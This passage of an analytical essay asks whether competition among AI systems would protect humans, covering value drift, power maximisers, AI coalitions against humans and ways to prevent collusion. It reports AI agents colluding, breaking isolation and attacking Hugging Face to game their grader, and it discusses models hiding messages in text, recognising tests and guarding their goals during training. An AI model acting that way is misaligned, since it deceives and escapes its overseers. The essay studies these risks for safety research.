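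A species can also destroy others without being a parasite or a predator. The Brighter Side of News gives the example of cyanobacteria, which changed the Earth's atmosphere through photosynthesis and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms. Feral AI could similarly use up energy, land or water that people need. A long arms race between feral and domesticated AI could do the same, even if neither side won.

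Boudry mentions one exception to his rule in a footnote. Our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction towards the end of the last ice age. He explains this as a contest between a uniquely intelligent species with advanced technology and some large, dumb animals. People fear a very similar contest between humans and far more intelligent AI, so the exception may be a better guide to AI than the rule. The hunters could also switch to other food as their prey grew scarce, whereas a predator that depends on one kind of prey starves.

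Boudry answers that feral AI would have to compete with benign, domesticated AI, whereas the large animals had no such allies. This is his strongest point, but it makes human survival depend on the domesticated systems, which would have to match the feral ones in ability, stay loyal, and remain under human control while people bred them to fight better. The trade-off between usefulness and control that Müller and colleagues describe would make this harder, because a defender that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't. Boudry himself says that the defenders must be "docile, well-aligned AIs". His argument therefore supports the modest form of the suggestion, in which a balance helps if alignment partly fails, but not the bold form, because somebody has to align the defenders first.

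Escaped AI might not become ruthless at once. One reader of the essay pointed out that feral dogs still differ from wolves. They wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because people shaped their ancestors. AI bred to be docile might similarly stay docile for some time after its escape. How long would depend on whether its copies and successors kept its original values.

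## Do values survive copying, retraining and competition?

A population of AI systems can lose its concern for humans in two ways. The first is value drift, in which the values of copies, retrained versions and successors gradually change without anyone intending it. The second is selection, in which systems that spend resources on people become rare because they multiply more slowly than systems that don't, even if every system passes on its values perfectly.

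Value retention means that a system, its copies and its successors keep the same values. Any lasting balance that relies on caring AI systems needs both value retention and some way to make up for those systems' slower growth.

### Why competition might remove costly values

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom disputes the idea that evolution tends to produce more and more worthwhile forms of life. He imagines an economy of minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. In one scenario, these minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software because it does the job better, until no conscious mind is left. In another, minds that do nothing but repetitive work outcompete minds that spend time on friendship, humour or music. Either world might be rich and technologically advanced but contain very little that we would value.

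Bostrom considers two remedies. A society could prevent variants that lack these values from arising, or it could change what evolution rewards, for example through taxes. He argues that only a singleton could control evolution in this way, because a community that restrained itself while its neighbours didn't would be outcompeted by them. So for Bostrom the problem comes from having many independent powers, and a balance between them would leave it unsolved.

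Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) finds the same process in everyday life and names it after a god who grants victory in return for child sacrifice. In one example, rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their free time making art. Once the island is full, a sect that gives up art to look for food leaves more offspring than the others. After some generations, no rat makes art and any sect that revives it dies out, even if no rat wanted this outcome.

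Alexander thinks four things have held the process back among humans: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the fact that companies and politicians mostly succeed by pleasing people. He expects technology to weaken all of them. For example, a coffee plantation has to offer wages that people will accept, but only until somebody invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply. His proposed solution is an AI that shares human values and gets so far ahead that it can permanently suppress every competitor.

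Alexander also describes a monarch as someone who has already won every competition, so no rival can force him to act, but warns that the country then depends on one man's whims. Several readers objected that real monarchs compete all the time, because they need generals and officials who might replace them. An AI that staffed its government with copies of itself would be freer from such competition than a king, provided the copies kept its values.

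Nintil's blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume people are completely selfish. According to the post, niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. This is a fair point about people, and Millidge's claim that competition created human kindness is another reason for hope. But if the unselfish 5% slows an AI system's growth, selection will work against it, as it did against the rats' art.

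### Copying whatever the rivals do

A caring AI might not have to grow more slowly than its uncaring rivals. It could act as they do, gather as much power, and differ only in what it finally does with that power. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) gave this idea its usual name. The post assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, meaning useful for many different goals, since people may not yet know what they will want.

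The name comes from an old proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a method that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, then pretend to be second and use the same method. Since an extra mark never hurts, both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such method exists. The proof works only because both players have the same moves and want the same thing.

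In an example that applies the argument to AI, humans and their AI systems control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans and their systems can divide into 99 coalitions with 1% each, and every coalition can copy the unaligned AI's strategy. On average, they should then end up with 99% of the future. They could do better by cooperating to shut the unaligned AI down.

This reply assumes that engineers have solved alignment. Christiano says explicitly in his essay that otherwise an unaligned AI could use superhuman thinking that humans could not match. So strategy-stealing cannot support the bold form of the suggestion, that competition makes alignment unnecessary. It could support the more modest hope that caring AI systems, once built, will not be outcompeted.

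The computer scientist Wei Dai questioned even that hope. He thought the word "assumption" was misleading, because this was a goal to work towards, and Christiano agreed that the goal needed a better name. Dai also pointed out that people make mistakes, so an AI that defers to them will do worse than one that ignores them. He added that people cannot copy a strategy too complex for them to understand. Christiano answered that they need not understand it, because they could ask an AI to acquire influence for them and make sure they stayed in control of it.

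Dai also objects that many people care mostly about the near future, so an AI that cares about the distant future can save while they spend. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage. If the human side holds 99% of all resources and spends half of its share once, it still holds 98% of what remains. Dai replied that even a one-time advantage might deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value. A loss that recurs in every generation would be much more serious, and Carlsmith has looked for such losses.

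### Where copying fails

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, Carlsmith distinguished labour from the values that direct it. Parents who are bad at guarding can still protect their children by hiring a security guard. He expects people to become useless as workers, but AI systems could still compete successfully on behalf of human values. He then asked whether human values would themselves put an AI at a disadvantage, even if engineers could give it any values they liked.

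Some competition is bad for all the competitors. Two states in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, and two civilisations racing to settle the galaxy might both regret the resources they use up. Every side would like to stop, so the remedy is an agreement that each can trust the others to keep. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

An agreement is no help against a rival that has no reason to sign it. Carlsmith imagines AIs that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, and suggests calling them "power maximisers". Suppose an AI could reach the next galaxy 1% faster by burning up the one it is in. An AI that wants paperclips would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it has reason to sign a treaty against burning. A power maximiser does not, because burning galaxies to expand faster is what it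 wants. An AI that cares about people cannot copy this strategy without destroying the resources it meant to use for them.

He thinks *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't separate these two problems clearly enough. The difference matters for any proposed balance because AI systems that all regret their arms race might negotiate an end to it, whereas just one power maximiser could keep it going.

Carlsmith lists several other handicaps that good values might bring:

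- A caring AI may refuse to lie, steal or break promises, while its rival does whatever works.
- The most competitive strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, which would count as a cost only for an AI that minds them.
- An AI that protects frail biological humans has a weak point that its rival lacks.
- An AI that doesn't mind value drift saves the expense of preventing it.
- Some values may be easier to persuade others of, and an AI that never stops to reflect can act sooner.

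Of the handicaps an AI takes on by caring about humans, their frailty most directly affects whether humanity survives. People need breathable air, a narrow range of temperatures and land for crops. If a rival gains an advantage by running its factories in a way that ruins these, a caring AI can adopt the same methods only by killing the people it wanted to protect. A rival can also put pressure on the caring AI by threatening those people.

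An audience member objected that these handicaps depend on which rival one picks, since another AI with bad values might also refuse to lie or need to protect something fragile. Carlsmith conceded that choosing the most troublesome rival is a bit of a cheat, and that there is reason for hope if no such rival ever comes into existence. Another audience member pointed out that no full power maximisers exist today. Carlsmith replied that the pressure works by degrees. An agent that starts to value money or power a little for its own sake may gain a small advantage, and an agent that values them more may gain a larger one.

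A reader of the transcript thought the danger was smaller than it sounds, because space is so large that whoever reaches some resources first can probably defend them easily. This reader gave perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, and concluded that letting power maximisers compete freely would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. Even if that is right about galaxies, it is little reassurance on Earth, where humans and AI systems would share one atmosphere from the start.

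Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require somebody to stop power maximisers from arising or growing too strong. This also frightens him, because a body able to do it could become a tyranny or end all growth and discovery. He is uncertain how bad a world of power maximisers would be. It would need great intelligence and might contain consciousness and endless variety, but none of that would require humans.

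### How a small cost adds up

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much a recurring handicap matters. Suppose there are two kinds of AI system, carers and non-carers, and every system copies its values perfectly. Carers give up 1% of their growth in each generation to look after humans, so on average a carer leaves 0.99 copies for every copy a non-carer leaves.

At the start, 99% of the systems are carers. After *n* generations, the ratio of carers to non-carers is 99 × 0.99ⁿ. Carers are down to half the population when *n* is ln 99 ÷ −ln 0.99, or about 457, and to 1% after about 914 generations. They lose their majority in 38 years if a generation lasts a month, or in 15 months if it lasts a day.

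| Cost of care per generation | Generations until carers are half | Generations until carers are 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 87 |
| 1% | 457 | 914 |
| 0.1% | 4,593 | 9,186 |

If only one system in a million is a non-carer at the start, carers still fall to half the population after about 1,375 generations. Starting with ten thousand times fewer non-carers only triples the time this takes.

Reducing the carers' competitive disadvantage helps far more. If it were a billionth per generation, in line with the Redwood Research estimate for an AI in full control, carers would keep their majority for about 4.6 billion generations. But that estimate doesn't apply to AI systems in an industrial race, and the suggestion that AI systems will balance each other assumes they remain rivals.

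### Three ways out

In terms of the model, Christiano's reply is that carers can keep their majority by waiting until growth has ended to look after people. While there is still something to compete for, they would grow exactly as fast as non-carers, so they would still hold 99% of everything when growth ended. If growth ended soon enough, carers would keep their majority without waiting. If looking after people slows their growth by 1% per generation, they still make up 83% of the population after 300 generations.

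But humans would need food and air throughout the 457 generations, so carers would always have to devote at least a bare minimum of resources to them. The slower decline in the bottom row of the table shows what carers would gain by keeping that minimum small.

Putting off care also leaves the value unused for a long time, and selection neither removes nor protects a value that never affects behaviour. Fish that moved into dark caves lost their eyes over many generations, partly because selection no longer removed mutations that damaged their sight. If one copy in a thousand lost its dormant concern for people in each generation, only about 63% of the original carers' descendants would still have it after 457 generations.

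Care could also survive if non-carers faced a penalty larger than the growth carers lose by caring. If every non-carer loses 1.5% of its growth in each generation while carers lose 1%, carers grow faster. Catching non-carers is harder than penalizing them. If inspectors identify only a tenth of them in each generation, the penalty has to take more than 10% of a caught system's growth. If carers alone support the inspectors, the penalty must also offset the growth they lose by doing so. A singleton could impose such a penalty, as Bostrom proposed, and so could AI systems that police each other, if enough of them wanted to.

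Carers would also be safe if no non-carers ever arose, but that requires every system to start as a carer and copying to be almost perfect. Suppose every system does start as a carer, but carers make 1% fewer copies per generation than non-carers, and one copy in 100,000 loses its concern for people. Carers then fall to half of the population after about 688 generations. People can also remove a trained trait on purpose. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the safety refusals of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, and that the model kept most of its ordinary abilities.

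Copying errors matter less if somebody repairs them. Suppose carers find 2% of the non-carers in each generation and restore their concern for people. The remaining non-carers then multiply by 0.98 for every 0.99 among carers, so they stay rare. A LessWrong reader observed that the human body does something similar, keeping tens of trillions of cells cooperating even though a cell that multiplied selfishly would outgrow its neighbours for a while. But cells in a body share almost all their genes and die if a cancer kills the body. Rival AI systems may lack both of these reasons to cooperate.

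### Perfect copying and imperfect copying

Perfect value retention therefore has a drawback as well as benefits. If all AI systems had the same values and passed them on without error, evolution could no longer change those values. Even a slight error in the first systems' values would persist in all their successors, and later competition would not correct it. People would have to solve alignment before the copying began, which the bold form was meant to make unnecessary.

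If AI systems don't fully keep their values when they are copied or retrained, competition can shift those values towards whichever ones spread. So someone who expects AI systems to evolve towards a good arrangement cannot also rely on them to keep the good values people gave them.

*Will Values and Competition Decouple?*, an essay on LessWrong, gives at least a 30% chance that AI systems' values will go on changing under competition indefinitely. It disputes the view of many researchers, who expect AI systems to become able to retain their values almost perfectly. Values and competition "decouple" if competition stops affecting which values survive. That could happen because one AI takes over and fixes its own goals, or because many AI systems learn to build successors that share their values exactly.

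The essay's main argument concerns AI systems that build better successors. An AI with particular goals has to make sure that each successor shares them. An AI that would accept any of its successors gaining power can skip most of these checks and try bolder designs. Strategy-stealing fails here because the first AI can't copy this approach without risking successors that don't share its goals.

Even a careful AI might accept drift if checking its successors slowed its growth too much. Suppose that thorough checks reduce the number of successors by 5% in each generation, and that without checks 2% of successors lose their maker's values. After 50 generations with checks, all of the AI's descendants share its values, but there are only 8% as many as there would have been without checks. Without checks, 36% of the larger population still share its values. So an AI that wanted only to spread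 its values would do better to skip the checks. If checks reduced the number of successors by only 1% in each generation, it would do better to check, because there would be 61% as many descendants as without checks, and all of them would share its values.

TheAI's decision therefore depends heavily on the resources that checking takes, and a reader challenged the essay on this point. The reader argued that a thousand years after AI systems begin to improve themselves, they will be taking stars apart, and the computation needed to verify a successor will be trivial. An AI would have to work out the theory of alignment only once, perhaps with great effort, and could then apply it easily for ever. A hostile successor would be so damaging that any sensible AI would be willing to spend ten times the resources the checks required.

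The essay's anonymous writer replied that alignment may get harder as minds become more capable. A superintelligence could surely work out how to align a human-level mind in five minutes, but it would need to align a successor that was also superintelligent and perhaps had a new design. An AI that resembles today's neural networks might understand how its own weights produce its goals no better than a human researcher would.

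Neither can prove the point, because nobody knows how hard alignment is for a superintelligence. But the reader's argument is about a distant future in which the theory is finished. The reader allowed that an early AI might have to make significant sacrifices and that some values might degrade quickly. Humans would be most exposed during this early period.

According to the essay, continued competition would cause any plan in which a human-serving AI first competes for power and later hands it over to fail, but it would also weaken fanatical goals, such as filling the universe with paperclips. The writer guesses that a future run by the resulting AI systems would be about 10% as good as one in which humans stay in control, much like a future run by an unknown alien species. This guess is about how good the future would be, and a future without humans could still score 10%.

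However, competition need not erase all of a system's original traits. Animals have competed fiercely for hundreds of millions of years and still carry physical quirks from very distant ancestors. The essay suggests that AI systems might similarly inherit many human traits, although nobody could predict which ones. Whether concern for humans is among them matters a great deal for human survival.

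### What current models do

People currently decide what each generation of AI models inherits from the last. The documents that set out how models should behave are provisional. OpenAI has described its document as written for only zero to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects important changes to its own. But Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour companies choose for today's models will strongly influence later and more powerful ones. Some traits may persist, but a developer can evidently lose or reverse others within a few versions, as when cooperation almost disappeared over the four generations of OpenAI's models that Affonso tested.

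A model that understood its own training might try to influence what its successors inherit. If it behaved in training as its developers expected, they would have less reason to change its goals. That would reduce drift, but a model with bad goals could protect them in the same way. This would make it even more important to get a model's values right before it can defend them.

Retraining can also change more than developers intend. In one experiment, a model trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in areas far removed from coding. Even a value that persists is of little use if it guides behavior only in the situations that training covered. Competition among AI systems that design their successors would be very different from anything in today's training.

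It is also hard to measure whether values survive, because a model's test answers may depend on what it thinks the test is for. OpenAI found that by the end of one kind of training, a model's reasoning about its tests had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training or in an alignment evaluation. A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what it rewards, for example by deciding to follow every instruction when the test checks whether it refuses dangerous ones. If a later version scores the same as an earlier one, its values may have survived, or it may only have made the same guess about the test.

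### What would settle the question

Researchers have not yet measured the quantities that matter most in the model, including the rate at which concern for people disappears when AI systems produce their own successors. To measure that rate, they could have an AI system train its successor, have that successor train the next, and continue for many generations without human corrections. To be 95% confident that fewer than one copy in 100,000 loses its concern, they would need about 300,000 copies without a single loss. With a few dozen copies, they could detect only very rapid drift.

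Researchers also need to measure how much caring about people puts a system at a competitive disadvantage. They could place caring and uncaring systems in the same market, give more computing time to those that earn more, and see how quickly each group's share of computing time changes. The experiment would need to include people who need something from the systems but have little to sell, because the games researchers have run so far leave them out. It should also vary how long the competition lasts, since a caring system that puts off helping might look the same as an uncaring one until the end.

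Both experiments depend on distinguishing real concern for people from behaviour a model produces because it expects a test. Better behavioural tests can help, but a dormant value produces no behaviour to observe. Researchers would need to find it by reading the model's aims from its internal workings, and to do this well enough to check a successor with fewer resources than its maker needs to build it.

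## Would rival AI systems combine and leave humans out?

Several AI systems of similar power could keep their separate values forever and still agree about what to do with people. If they all share the gains from removing humans, none of them has a reason to object, and the balance of power among them can be stable while humanity loses everything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for many years, expects very capable AI systems to form a natural coalition, with a balance of power among themselves in which humans have no part. Most people who disagree think such a coalition would be hard to hold together, or that some of its members would side with humans.

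### Why enemies would make a deal

An AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into pencils can't both get their way, but they could still prefer a deal to a war.

Suppose two equally strong AI systems, A and B, want the same 100 units of resources, which include the land and energy that people depend on. If they fight, the war destroys 30 units and each has an even chance of winning the other 70, so each can expect 35 on average. If they split the resources evenly without fighting, each gets 50. Any division that gives both of them more than 35 is better for both than war.

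A and B could also give humans 10 units and keep 45 each, which is still much better than fighting. So they could share with people and stay at peace, but neither has a selfish reason to share, because each gets 5 more by leaving people out. Two selfish systems would give humans a share only if humans could add something or do some damage. If human work raised the total from 100 to 108, A and B would gain by giving people anything less than 8 in return. If people could destroy 12 units before losing a war, A and B would do better to give them anything less than 12 than to attack. The 8 and the 12 would both shrink as AI systems learned to do people's work and to disarm them.

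Deals between AI systems can fail when the systems disagree about who would win a war. If A and B each believe they have a 75% chance of winning, each expects 52.5 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both that much. Better judgement about who would win makes this kind of war less likely, so very capable AI systems might fight less than humans do. But each system has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

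Two AI systems that each want to control everything can still gain by working together, as long as humans could otherwise switch both of them off. Suppose each AI values controlling everything at 1, and values both its rival's control and being switched off at 0. If they overthrow humanity together and then toss a coin for control, the plan is worth 0.5 to each. Only systems with exactly opposite goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible and making as few as possible, would gain nothing from the coin toss. People might try to build such a pair on purpose, but they would have to give each AI an exact goal, and nobody knows how to do that with modern AI.

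The coalition might break up later, when one member grew strong enough to remove the other, but by then it could be too late to save humanity.

### Selling help to one side

Humans might do better by helping whichever system offers them more. Suppose human help would raise A's chance of winning a war from 50% to 60%. A could then expect 42 units from a war and B 28. If they avoid the war and share the 30 units they save equally, A gets 57 and B gets 43. If humans help B instead, the figures are reversed. Each system would therefore offer humans up to 14 units to help it rather than its rival.

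| What A and B do | A gets | B gets | Humans get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight each other | 35 on average | 35 on average | 0 |
| Bid against each other for human help | 43 | 43 | 14 |
| Agree not to deal with humans | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Together, A and B do best by agreeing to ignore humans, but each has an incentive to cheat. If B keeps to the agreement, A can give humans 1 unit for their help and end up with 56. How much humans get therefore depends on whether AI systems can keep promises to each other and on how much human help is still worth.

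The LessWrong post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* explains why the agreement might hold. It imagines a tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. But the nations share a history, read each other's hints easily and meet far more often than either meets the tribe, so both soon work out the plan. The targeted nation makes its rival a better offer, and they divide the land. Although they feel no loyalty to each other, they have many chances to bargain, and the tribe is absent from most of their meetings.

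European rivals have sometimes cooperated at the expense of weaker outsiders. In 1900, Britain, France, Germany and Russia all sent troops to China to suppress the Boxer Rebellion, and 14 years later Germany was at war with the other three. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European rivals agreed on rules for claiming African territory without any African state taking part. The balance of power in Europe helped to prevent a general war there for decades, but it did little to protect the people those powers were colonising.

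One reader of the post replied that colonisers mostly raced and fought each other, and that local peoples did pick sides. The reader thought the choice of ally mattered a good deal, citing the Cherokee, who fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. This is a fair correction, because the colonisers' agreements often broke down and some weaker groups profited. But the Cherokee's bargaining position depended on the United States having European rivals to fear in the region. By the 1830s it no longer had any, and it drove most of the Cherokee from their land.

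The comparison with colonisation may overstate humanity's prospects, because colonisers often wanted local workers, guides, soldiers and customers, whereas advanced AI systems might not need people in any of these roles.

### How AI systems could trust each other

The LessWrong post also lists some less familiar ways AI systems could reach an agreement, though its main argument doesn't depend on them. Very good reasoners might think so much alike that each could predict the others without communicating. Two close friends questioned separately might each guess the alibi the other would give, while a stranger arrested with them would tell a different story. Humans would be in the stranger's position. AI systems could also hide messages in ordinary text or code, using small choices of wording that people would not notice.

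A more thorough solution is for the systems to merge into one. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared cooperation between AI systems to cooperation between companies. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the larger company works for its benefit. Merging might suit AI systems much better than companies, because the systems could build a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals. For example, an AI that wants red paperclips and a weaker one that wants blue might settle on 70% red and 30% blue, and hand everything over to a successor that wants exactly that mix.

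Merging is attractive because it removes the opportunity to cheat. Suppose one country would have a 90% chance of conquering another, in a war that would cost each $1 trillion. Both would save money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with the stronger country winning on nine of the ten faces. But if the weaker country won the roll, the stronger one could go to war anyway. The weaker country would have to win both the roll and the war to stay independent, a 1% chance, so it has no reason to agree to the roll. After a merger, neither side has a separate army it could use to break the deal.

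This would undermine Hanson's hope that AI systems will keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect people, because AI systems that had merged would not need such laws between them. Merging could also put AI systems that obey humans at a disadvantage. If people can shut an AI down or change its goals, other systems have good reason not to merge with it, because people could then interfere with the merged AI too.

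Current AI systems cannot do any of this. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* points out that it is increasingly plausible that AI systems won't have explicit goals that could be combined, and that an AI may learn about as much from reading another system's code as people learn from each other's brain scans. An AI that breaks a promise may also be hard to punish, since it can copy itself.

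Even systems that understood each other's goals would have to combine them carefully. If a merged AI valued red and blue paperclips equally but needed half as much metal for a red one, it would make only red ones. The AI that wanted blue paperclips would have to foresee this and insist on a fixed share.

One answer to these doubts is that competition would favour systems whose goals are easy to inspect, because only they could merge. This is plausible in the long run, but the ability to check another mind's goals would help people too. If people had it first, they could tell which systems would keep promises to humans, and they would have solved much of the alignment problem. The danger is that AI systems will learn to inspect each other's goals before people can.

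### Is collusion fragile?

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* that people can arrange AI systems so that they fail to collude. He doesn't claim that every group of AI systems would fail, so describing a group that would succeed doesn't refute him. He stresses that his argument assumes no limit on the systems' intelligence.

His main reason is that defectors already make large human conspiracies difficult, and people could make AI systems differ from each other far more than humans do. Some arithmetic supports him. If 20 independent systems conspire and any one of them can expose the plot, each needs about a 96.6% chance of staying silent for the plot to have even odds of staying secret. With 1,000 systems, each needs about a 99.93% chance.

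Copies of one system are a harder case, because they give identical answers to identical questions. Drexler accepts that this needs careful thought, but he suggests several remedies. People can use systems that aren't copies of each other to propose and criticise, or to design and test. They can restrict communication between copies and withhold a shared clock, so that copies can't time their actions together. They can also return a system to a saved point and run it again to see whether it behaves differently under different conditions. Others add that an AI that receives one question at a time and then forgets it can't easily tell a test from a real request, so it risks being caught whenever it deceives.

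Yudkowsky answered that it takes some hubris to expect 20 entities, all much smarter than people and better off cooperating, to betray each other because people arranged it. He thought they might find a way to cooperate that nobody foresaw. Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He accepted that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asked what they would do with these systems before somebody built stronger ones six months later. Drexler would use them to design and build strong defences in advance, so that later systems could achieve little, whatever they planned.

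Drexler is right that nobody has shown that capable systems *must* collude, and a group that people have deliberately made diverse and kept apart is much less likely to collude than a group of copies. But his approach needs people to decide which systems exist, what information each has and which others it can communicate with. Rival systems in an open economy would have memories, clocks and private channels. His argument therefore supports careful human management of AI but offers little support for a self-sustaining balance. One person who finds Drexler convincing still expects two very capable systems debating each other to collude.

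### AI systems that partly care about people

The hostile coalition might also face a friendlier one, of the kind Millidge hopes for. Supporters of this argument expect partly aligned AI systems, which share some concern for people, to recognise each other and join forces, as the democracies did in the Second World War. They expect the other systems, whose goals are unrelated, to ally only out of necessity and to split up after a victory.

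Rival AI systems' mistakes might even cancel out. Suppose one AI wants to keep humans alive but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another wants to keep them alive and greatly increase it. A natural compromise is to keep humans alive and leave their capacity for pleasure unchanged.

This is one of the better reasons for hope, but the historical example is weaker than it looks. The democracies won in alliance with Stalin's Soviet Union, because they feared Germany more than they disliked communism. Partly aligned AI systems might also choose allies based on shared enemies more than shared values. Developers also train their systems on similar data with similar methods, so the systems may have the same faults. If all of them put human approval above human welfare, for example, a compromise between them would put approval first too.

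However, the friendlier coalition can help humans without winning a war. In the example with 100 units, suppose A cares about people and B doesn't. They still split the resources equally, and A can spend 5 of its 50 units on humans without asking B. Humans get a share if just one party to the deal cares about them, provided B doesn't ruin the air or water that people depend on. If B would, A has to bargain for those as well. This works only if somebody has succeeded in making A care, so it supports only the modest form of the suggestion.

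Another argument against the idea that AI systems would unite against humans is that people with conflicting values mostly live together peacefully under law. On this view, wars result more from institutions breaking down than from differences in values, and future wars are more likely to be fought between alliances of AI systems and humans than between all AI systems and all humans. For example, an AI that escaped from an American company might ally with North Korea. Humans would also struggle to unite, because each group would be tempted to make its own deal with an AI.

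This is a realistic picture of the early years. It matches the table row where A and B bid for human help. The situation lasts as long as that help is worth buying and the AI systems can't agree to stop buying it. Law can extend it, as long as the AI systems can't remove the law's protection from humans while keeping it for themselves.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to fool their grader and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This is the best-documented case of AI agents organising themselves on a large scale. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

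OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks, some of them impossible. It meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents organised themselves as they went along. Some handed out assignments, and others recruited volunteers. They developed rules for pausing or vetoing each other's actions. Several gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. The investigators noticed no free riders and only a few explicit trades.

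Of 533 agents that were active when the attack began, over 90% soon took part, although many recognised that it was outside their task. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. The investigators' search found between three and six agents that thought about alerting humans, and none that tried. If 1,200 agents had decided independently, their unanimous silence would mean that each had less than about a 0.25% chance of reporting the others, which is how reliable the members of a very large conspiracy need to be.

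But the decisions were far from independent. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Their aims were also compatible. When one agent found a way to cheat, the others could use it too, so they had little reason to compete. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had received some training in collaborating with each other, which may explain part of their behaviour. No one had offered them the kind of reward for informing that Brin proposes, and some of those that considered reporting saw no easy way to do it.

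The incident is therefore strong evidence that copies with a common purpose can coordinate quickly and won't necessarily report each other. It also counts against any plan that assumes developers can reliably keep agents apart. It is only weak evidence about rivals with different goals, because it involved none.

Even these near-identical agents had trouble trusting each other. Some ignored requests to wait or overwrote each other's work. After one accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signature it apparently hadn't checked. A signature proves only who sent a message. Systems with conflicting goals would also need to know whether the sender will keep its promises, which is harder to establish.

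### Do language models favour other models?

AI systems might leave humans out without any plan, because they preferred to deal with each other. Laurito and colleagues reported that language models favour text written by language models. A reanalysis of their data, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), compared which model wrote each text with which model chose it. The models shared a taste for machine-written text, but the reanalysis detected no extra preference for a model's own writing. This looks more like a liking for a certain style than loyalty to one's own kind, but it could still put people at a disadvantage if AI systems increasingly choose whom to hire or buy from.

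*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models' trust in algorithms depended on how the researchers asked about it. When the models had to choose between a human adviser and an algorithm and could see how well each had performed, they generally chose the algorithm even though it had done worse. A selfish bargainer would have picked the better performer, so this seems to be a bias rather than a strategy.

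Models also seem to favor AI as a subject. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models often ranked AI first when they gave advice about investments, studies, careers or start-ups. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' salary predictions by about 10%. But recommending a career in AI is very different from siding with an AI against a person, and the models may simply be repeating the enthusiasm for AI that is common in recent human writing.

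These biases could make exclusion easier, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A and B leave humans out of their deal because each then gets 50 units instead of 45, whether or not they favor each other. An AI with a mild preference for other AI systems would still deal with humans if the humans made a better offer.

### Testing real rivals

An informative experiment would train models from different developers to pursue conflicting goals and give them something scarce to divide. It would also include a weaker party standing in for humans, able to offer some help and do some damage. Researchers could then gradually reduce that party's strength and measure its share. If the share falls in line with what the party can add or destroy, the bargaining example is roughly right. If the share stays well above that level, some other motive is protecting the weaker party, and researchers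 could look for its source.

Researchers should run the experiment with and without letting the models make binding agreements. In the example, humans get up to 14 units when A and B bid against each other and nothing when A and B can promise not to. A similar drop in the experiment would be evidence against relying on rivalry between AI systems to protect humans. To test Drexler's argument, researchers could compare groups of copies of one model with groups of very different models, and offer a reward to any model that exposes a plot against the weaker party.

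Good results would not be conclusive, because much more capable models may behave differently from today's. It would therefore also help to track whether AI systems can work out each other's goals from their internal workings, and whether people can do so equally well. If AI systems become better at this than people, they could begin to make deals that only they can verify.

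## Would a stable equilibrium have a place for humans?

A balance among AI systems could last for millions of years with no humans in it. People who expect humans to have a place in such a balance often point to forests or markets, where many kinds of participants coexist and none has taken over.

But a forest contains only what survived there. Any complicated system that has lasted a long time has settled into some kind of balance, and whatever found no place in it is gone. Suppose ten species reach each of a thousand islands, and competition eliminates seven on each. A later visitor who finds three species living in balance on every island might conclude that new arrivals usually find a niche, although 70% of them died out.

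Biologists estimate that more than 99% of species that ever lived are extinct. That took billions of years, and some of those species evolved into others, but a single introduced species can eliminate many others much faster. After people introduced the Nile perch to Lake Victoria in the 1950s, roughly 200 species of cichlid fish disappeared within a few decades. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. Failure is common in markets too, where about half of new American businesses close within five years.

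Horses may be a closer comparison, because machines took over their work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and lorries did the same work for less, so owners stopped breeding replacements, without anyone setting out to destroy the animals. Horse numbers later recovered to several million, mostly because people enjoy riding. AI systems might not get similar enjoyment from having humans around.

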